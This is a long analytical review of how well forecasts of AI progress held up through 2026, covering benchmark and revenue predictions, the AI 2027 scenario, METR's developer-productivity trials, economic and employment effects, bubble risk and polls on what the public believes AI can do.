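His forecasts were higher than most but often still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize-level problem by the end of 2027. However, his forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 looked on track in October.

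Revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies. By his count, three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred.

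Todd chose which forecasts to include, and most of them concern mathematics, programming and revenue, which grew unusually fast. He also has a stake in the answer, because readers had accused his March 2025 article about human-level AI of repeating company hype. So his ranking is weaker evidence than the 2022 tournament, where the institute set the questions in advance and scored everyone on them. But both rank experts and superforecasters in the same order on AI.

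### Why a rise from 2% to 4% looks small

Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he read a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two percentage points instead of a doubling. The table projects a benchmark's future scores under each reading, assuming the rise took three months.

| Months from the start | Adding 2 points every 3 months | Doubling the odds every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
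| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% |
| 12 | 10% | 25% |
| 18 | 14% | 57% |
| 24 | 18% | 84% |

The two forecasts are almost the same for the first six months, so early results can't show which is right. After two years, the forecasts differ by 66 points.

Extrapolating the odds of a correct answer can forecast FrontierMath scores well, but the result depends on the starting score. The best score rose from 2% when the AI Digest survey opened to 40.7% a year later, about a 34-fold increase in the odds. Extending that pace by nine months gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But o3 had reached 24% within weeks of the survey's opening. A forecaster who started from 24% would have seen the odds only double in 2025 and predicted about 55% for the same date.

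Forecasters also have to decide which trend to extend, and Todd says he made his other mistake here. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the best-known detailed forecast of AI progress. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Many people saw it as extreme hype, but it included enough numbers to be checked against actual progress.

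Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of its pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At that rate, something the scenario placed a year after publication would take about eighteen months. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

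These grades depend on the authors' own choices. The 65% figure averages over categories of prediction, whereas averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. For time horizons, they report progress at both 104% and 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph they first published contained an error and did not match their model. Still, the scenario, which many people dismissed as fantasy, was closer on most of these measures than the median expert was on mathematics. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

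On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

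This evidence calls for caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong, but METR's estimate could also be too high, and METR itself called AI's share of the acceleration a guess. Measured abilities are still behind the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario's pace implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but the best models in November had probably reached only about seven hours.

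*Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024 that also predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four as undecided.

### What company leaders promised

The heads of AI companies have missed some of their most famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed. One was Hinton's about radiologists, whose number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The other three came from company leaders:

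- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce.
- Elon Musk, who founded xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.

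Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check, and it failed. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, he later said it was true within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many teams there. His original forecast wasn't limited to Anthropic. By October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, so something like his forecast came true inside leading AI companies about a year late. Nobody has shown that it is true of software in general.

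Altman's "may" makes his prediction hard to refute. The models that Willison found dependable came out in November 2025, so Altman was right with about a month to spare if he meant that programmers would have an agent they could rely on, but wrong if he meant that agents would visibly change what companies in general produce. Musk was wrong, and Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) notes that he had been predicting human-level AI "within the next year" for several years.

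The Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, so its record of one correct prediction in five doesn't show how often company leaders are right. The correct one, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, also shows the risk of being too cautious, because the superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance in 2022.

Todd's rule of allowing up to three times as long as the leaders say works fairly well for predicting what a model can do but badly for predicting how widely people will use it, as Amodei's forecast shows. People inside the companies still expect far more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Because that question is only about ability, the record since 2022 suggests the staff are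 more likely to be right.

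## If the models are so capable, why is so little visible at work and in the economy?

Forecasters who correctly predicted what AI could do were often wrong about how soon it would change people's work. One possible reason is that a capable model doesn't always make its user more productive. The best-known evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. In early 2025, it tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster.

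### The programmers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed repairs and additions that their project needed, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

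The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers forecast −24% beforehand and estimated −20% afterwards. The measured result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes, later believed they had needed 48, and really needed about 71. Outside experts did no better, since economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

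Several earlier studies had found that AI raised developers' output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by things like lines of code. A developer can write longer code, or split one change into three, without getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI. Even on those tasks, developers could ignore the AI tools when they didn't expect them to help. The slowdown therefore suggests that developers often chose to use AI when working without it would have been faster, and did not notice.

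This is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, but much weaker evidence about AI in general. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and fewer than half had used the main tool, a code editor called Cursor, before. They mostly used it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the better of which had a time horizon of about an hour. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up developers in the same setting.

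### What happened when METR tried again

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial had started to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, although a pay cut to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

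Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of four hours each, and AI would save three hours on three of them and nothing on the rest. The true saving is 9 hours out of 40, or about 22%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long a task had taken them. METR called its new data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown, and began redesigning the study.

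Other ways of measuring the gain also have faults. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but METR's trial that spring measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value is not the same as speed, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the estimates of the current gain too. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

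Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, an assumption that Becker and colleagues had designed their trial to avoid. Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by asking AI models how long an unaided engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, an engineer produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI.

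The original slowdown almost certainly doesn't apply to programmers using the agents of late 2026, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for them.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, a month after METR published its trial, newspapers covered a more sweeping figure from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. The report said that companies had spent $30–40 billion on generative AI and that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return". It drew on a review of more than 300 public AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders.

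The 95% figure changed meaning as it spread. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report as finding that 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value", while most of the rest had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact". The headline of Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) was that 95% of pilots "are failing". But a company that runs ten pilots and profits from one has a 90% failure rate and can still earn a positive return, so the share of pilots that fail does not measure the share of companies that gain nothing.

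The test for success was also strict. A pilot that saves each employee an hour a week may never show up in the accounts, especially if the company checks after only a few months and didn't measure the hours beforehand. "No measurable impact" covers both projects that achieved nothing and projects whose results nobody could trace. The 95% also applies only to formal company investments. According to Fortune (2025), the same report found employees at more than 90% of companies using personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions.

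In a sample this small, a 5% rate also means very few successes, fewer than three of 52 organisations or about eight of 153 leaders. The claim is reasonable evidence that companies found it hard to turn AI into profit in early 2025, but it can't establish an exact failure rate, and it doesn't cover the agents that became dependable later that year.

Larger surveys give a less dramatic picture. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The two figures are compatible because most firms are small and many employees use AI on their own initiative. A survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives thought AI had raised productivity more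 than their firms' measured results showed, a gap similar to the one METR had found among programmers. They attributed the gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to cutting costs.

*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026) reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three kinds. Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI. Most have hardly started. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and are gaining a lot. If all firms were the same size, and 10% of them became 20% more productive while another 20% became 5% less productive and the rest stayed the same, average productivity would rise by only 1%. The national average can therefore barely move even when productivity changes a lot at some firms.

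### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted this sort of delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but only after a long time. A new ability has to pass through four stages before it changes the economy. The examples in the table come from a presentation by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

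| Stage | Example | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Language models | Solving research problems, and learning from how people use earlier systems |
| A product | A code editor with AI | Making a model dependable and convenient for a particular job |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning what the tool is good for and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changing organisations, professions and laws |

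Better models mostly speed up the first two stages. The last stage is usually the slowest because it requires many people to agree. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everybody can see the drawbacks. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that electricity took from the 1890s until about 1920 to overtake steam in American factories, and that the change was complete only in the 1940s.

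Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it back. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's week and AI makes it ten times as fast, the week's work gets done 1.37 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the work would get done only 1.43 times as fast. To gain more, the firm has to change the other 70%, which is meetings, reviews, decisions and waiting for other people. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in law and science, faster work may just mean that competitors all produce more and nobody is better off.

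They also object to the usual evidence that people are adopting AI at record speed. "Deployment is not diffusion", they write, meaning that a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day without many of them using it for anything that matters. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

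Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. The essay argues that AI will change society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. By that logic, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough, such as the mathematical results of 2026, is evidence for or against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers find it almost tautological, and when people asked what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. It would count against the thesis if a large occupation, preferably one other than programming, changed within a year or two of AI learning to do its tasks.

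### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI agent can do some of the work of adopting AI, such as rewriting a company's old software, connecting its databases, drafting new procedures and teaching the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. AI also takes instructions in ordinary language, so users have less to learn than they did with computers. If AI does much of the work of its own adoption, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how long adoption will take. *Lab vs. Life* notes that some people go further and suggest that an AI with superhuman programming skills would have picked up general abilities that let it move into other fields without much feedback from users.

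Narayanan replies, in remarks that O'Reilly published, that even AI able to improve itself would still follow the usual pattern, because the obstacles lie outside the system and a better technical design cannot remove them. This is convincing for liability and regulation, since a better model does not change who is liable when a hospital follows its advice, or require a regulator to act faster. It is less convincing for the shortage of programmers who can connect AI to old software, which is also outside the model but which a better model does relieve. New firms can also avoid reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

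The evidence for rapid change is so far strongest in software, where programmers went from distrusting agents to relying on them within months. Elsewhere, the evidence still favours slow change. Even the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, a claim that employment figures would not settle.

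### Revenue, investment and growth

AI companies' sales, by contrast, have grown quickly. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, by Todd's count, having more than tripled since the end of 2025. Customers are evidently willing to pay for AI, though that doesn't prove they earn the money back.

Yet even if every customer were American, $100 billion would be only about 0.3% of American GDP. If customers gained two dollars in extra output for each dollar they spent, that output would be about 0.6% of GDP, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

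Spending on data centres is much larger. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts it at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP, including the computers and communications equipment inside. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the economy would be if this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. But American companies import about three quarters of what they buy for the buildout, and GDP counts only domestic production. Excluding imports removes about 1 percentage point, which leaves GDP about 0.3% higher than it would have been.

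The rise in share prices has added a similar amount by encouraging spending. Furman estimates that the two effects together have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The boom has also coincided with weakness elsewhere. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year.

A year earlier, however, Furman had calculated that the American economy would hardly have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). He left that investment out of the total but did not account for the fewer imports and probably lower interest rates there would have been without the boom. The newer figure is a better estimate of how much AI investment has helped growth, though Furman stresses that it comes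 from a single model.

None of this measures whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman leaves that out of his estimate and calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect looks small so far, and think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually. After a big upward revision to the national figures in March 2026, however, the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains researchers had found in individual tasks were starting to appear in the totals.

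### Young workers

If AI is replacing anyone, it may be people at the start of their careers, who do more of the routine work that models handle well. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP and found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. This left employment in the most exposed group 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the least exposed, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and there is no similar gap among experienced workers.

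The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which suggests that AI may have contributed to it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

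*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. This is consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take another kind of job and never be counted as unemployed.

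*Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026 and written by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else caused at least part of the decline.

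The French and American payroll results both show firms hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, so AI is plausibly having some effect. The Canadian result is a reason not to attribute the whole drop to AI.

### How a bubble can form around something that works

A bubble is a period in which investors pay more for assets than the assets will ever earn. Whether AI is in one depends on prices, costs and timing as well as on what the models can do. The internet is a precedent. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrongly predicted that by 2005 it would have affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points out that a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way when Krugman wrote this. Investors had nevertheless overpaid for technology shares, which crashed in 2000.

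Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection by economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than railways, highways or telecommunications took during their booms.

Slow adoption could ruin such an investment even if every technical promise came true. Suppose a data centre's equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10% annual return. Each dollar they spend must then bring in about 23 cents a year after running costs:

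0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.23

At that rate, one year's spending of $840 billion would have to earn about $193 billion a year for six years. (Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and Google, Microsoft and others earn money from AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.) If the predicted customers arrive two years late, the equipment still wears out or becomes obsolete on schedule, so investors collect only the last four years of income, which is worth about 60 cents for each dollar they put in. A railway whose customers arrived two years late would lose much less, because it would keep earning for decades.

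Competition can have the same result, because companies with equally good models have to cut prices, which helps their customers at the expense of their shareholders.

On 23 July 2026 the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, according to Feng. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tesla had just reported strong revenue growth but were spending more cash than they took in. In *What the AI Bubble Means for the Economy*, Baker endorses Furman's comparison with the late 1990s and notes that by most measures share prices had reached record highs relative to earnings.

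The Federal Reserve's model implies that if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. But the model is based on how the economy behaved in the past, and Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly pay for data centres with forms of debt that hide the real risk. If lenders had losses they did not know about, the damage could be worse than the model predicts.

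## What does the public believe AI can do?

How quickly people adopt AI depends partly on what they think it can do, but pollsters seldom ask about that. They more often ask whether people like AI, or whether they expect it to do good or harm. The answers are mostly unfavourable, but many people may fear AI because they think it is powerful, so an unfavourable answer does not necessarily show doubt about the technology.

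### Fear and doubt

In June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, called this a surge in "AI skepticism", since only 37% had been more concerned in 2021. But people can be concerned about AI without doubting its abilities. The rise also came almost entirely between December 2022, when the figure was 38%, and August 2023, when it reached 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. AI has improved enormously since then, so the answers seem to depend very little on what it can do.

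In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. People who expect this usually, but not always, think AI can do the work. Bender and Hanna, for example, warn that companies will replace workers with automated services that do the job worse. Expecting job losses is therefore only weak evidence that people think AI is capable.

People also expect different things of AI in different fields. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a randomly recruited American panel. In the spring, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years and 16% a negative one. In the summer, 12% expected a positive effect on jobs and 58% a negative one. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 72% expected it to help medical research, compared with 31% of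 those who had not used it, but nearly equal shares of the two groups (57% and 58%) expected it to harm jobs. This pattern could come from a higher opinion of AI's abilities among frequent users, but not from a general liking for it, since an AI that is good at difficult work might help patients but hurt employees.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly chosen adults in March, asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and then asked whose reading they would want. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on the human alone and 81% wanted both. Wanting both can be sensible, because a second reader may catch the first one's mistakes. But the 14% preferred the human even when asked to assume the human was less accurate, so people who refuse to use AI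 don't always think it works badly.

### Polls that ask about ability

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults to compare AI with humans at three kinds of question:

| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys online and weights their answers to match the population. The margin of error was about 4 points, so the public was close to evenly split on reasoning. People who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three.

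Another part of the poll shows how easily feelings unrelated to AI affect the answers. People said that AI thinks better than the average person by a margin of 4 points, but the margin was 13 points when AI was compared with Democrats and 15 when it was compared with Republicans, even though most Americans support one of the two parties. Some 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said the same of Joe Biden, but many of them were presumably giving their opinion of the politician.

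Questions about particular jobs are more informative, especially when a pollster repeats them. YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 adults in August 2025 how capable AI was at various tasks compared with professionals, and how capable it would be in a decade. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults the same questions in spring 2026. The table shows the share who answered "somewhat better" or "much better" for the ten tasks that both surveys covered in full.

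| Task | Better now, 2025 | Better now, 2026 | Better in a decade, 2025 | Better in a decade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 47% | 57% | 45% |
| Creating software | 29% | 34% | 44% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 26% | 34% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 22% | 32% | 31% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 22% | 28% | 24% |
| Writing news articles | 17% | 20% | 27% | 24% |
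| Providing customer service | 15% | 18% | 25% | 20% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 14% | 23% | 22% |
| Writing TV scripts | 14% | 14% | 19% | 19% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 10% | 16% | 14% |

The public's opinion of present AI rose by about 2 points on average. None of the individual changes is convincing, because the difference between two samples of this size can easily be off by 6 points. But seven of the ten figures rose and only two fell, which suggests that opinion did improve slightly.

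The ten-year answers are harder to believe. The share expecting AI to be better than professional translators in a decade fell from 57% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, below the 47% who said that year that AI was already better. Few people can really expect AI to get worse at translating. YouGov asked about the future first in 2025, but in 2026 it asked about the present first and showed each person a random 15 of the 22 tasks. More people also answered "not sure" in 2026. The changed survey may therefore explain the fall, which is poor evidence that Americans now expect less of AI. The fall does suggest that many people have no firm estimate and make one up when asked.

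Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a longer period, from 2023 to 2026. Over that time, the share of Americans who said AI does worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now rate AI as about equal to people. The share who rate it as better hardly changed, except for helping students with homework, where it rose from 26% to 29%. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. This is another reason to treat opinions of AI's ability separately from opinions of its effects.

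Quinnipiac also found that 51% of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. This is strong evidence that few Americans think progress has stalled. The answers are a poor measure of how capable they think AI is, because someone who expected almost nothing in 2023 could be surprised by modest progress. People surprised by past progress may also expect little more, as the public did when it forecast METR's time horizons.

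### What people have in mind

People think of different things when a pollster asks about "AI". In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. About half of adults did not use chatbots, so their opinions of AI must come from other products, the news or other people. Even chatbot users may be judging AI by a model much weaker than the best one.

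Some people may also rate AI low at a job because they believe the job requires feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience, meaning the capacity to feel and perceive, to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think this of any task on the list. In YouGov's 2026 survey, therapy, judging court cases and making ethical decisions were among the tasks for which the fewest people rated AI above professionals. Reports of a better model will not change the rating given by someone who believes a therapist must have feelings.

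The same problem affects questions about creativity. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI, most of them in Europe. Among the public, 74% strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, so neither figure represents a whole population. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions of creativity. People who think creativity requires intention can admire a model's story and still deny that the model was creative.

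### Trust in Britain and America

Asking people whether they trust AI's answers comes closer to measuring whether they think it is reliable. In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 British adults how much they trusted the accuracy of chatbots on several topics (*Large Language Models in the UK*, 2026). Between 63% and 71% trusted them at least somewhat on elections, legal matters, health, climate change and public services, compared with 38% on personal relationships. People trusted chatbots less than experts or online search, but more than newspapers and television.

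American polls seem to show much less trust, but they also disagree with one another. In February 2026, for instance, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI. The wording explains much of the variation:

| Survey | Answer counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, US, March 2026 | Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 21% |
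| YouGov, US, February 2026 | Trusts AI at least a fair amount | 35% |
| YouGov, US, spring 2026 | Trusts AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information | 47% |
| Enock and Margetts, UK, December 2025 | Trusts chatbots at least somewhat on health | 67% |

Another 49% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they could trust AI "only some of the time". Adding them to the 21% gives 70%, about the same as in Britain. The two answers are not equivalent, but a person who thinks chatbots are often right and sometimes wrong could reasonably give either. The British sample was also unusual because 93% had used a chatbot, compared with only 58% of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. They recruited their sample through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

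Regular users in the British survey had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting a chatbot's information, depending on the topic. Experience may have taught them that the answers are usually good, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more willing to use them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Trust also coexisted with worry, since 77% of the sample felt enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks.

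### When people overestimate AI

Polls show only what people believe AI can do. Experiments can compare those beliefs with AI's actual performance, and several have found that people overestimate AI.

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 participants a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Most lacked the expertise to check the answers. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers had the models express doubt in words that matched their internal confidence, participants judged the answers more accurately.

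The overestimate is partly a product of the test. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and Google's PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who judged these models by their usual performance would have been overconfident on this test. The models are also old. If people's confidence stayed the same while accuracy rose, the overestimate would shrink and might eventually become an underestimate. But the effect of long explanations does not depend on the model's accuracy, and there is no obvious reason for it to have disappeared.

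People may overestimate their ability to recognise AI's work, too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 56% were confident they could tell an authentic video from an AI-generated one, yet 28% said they had shared a video they later found out was AI-generated. The true share must be higher, since some people never find out.

### How one answer changes expectations of the next

Nobody can try a model on everything, so people generalise from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and tracking the positions of football players.

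For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not revise their estimate. A statistical model that the researchers trained on people's responses put the chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer from the AI and 32% after a right one. For example, seeing an AI correctly answer a basic question about colour was unlikely to change anyone's opinion of its chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

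A more capable model can be less useful if people generalise wrongly from what it does well. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it answers every question correctly. The same user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If these are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong.

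To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

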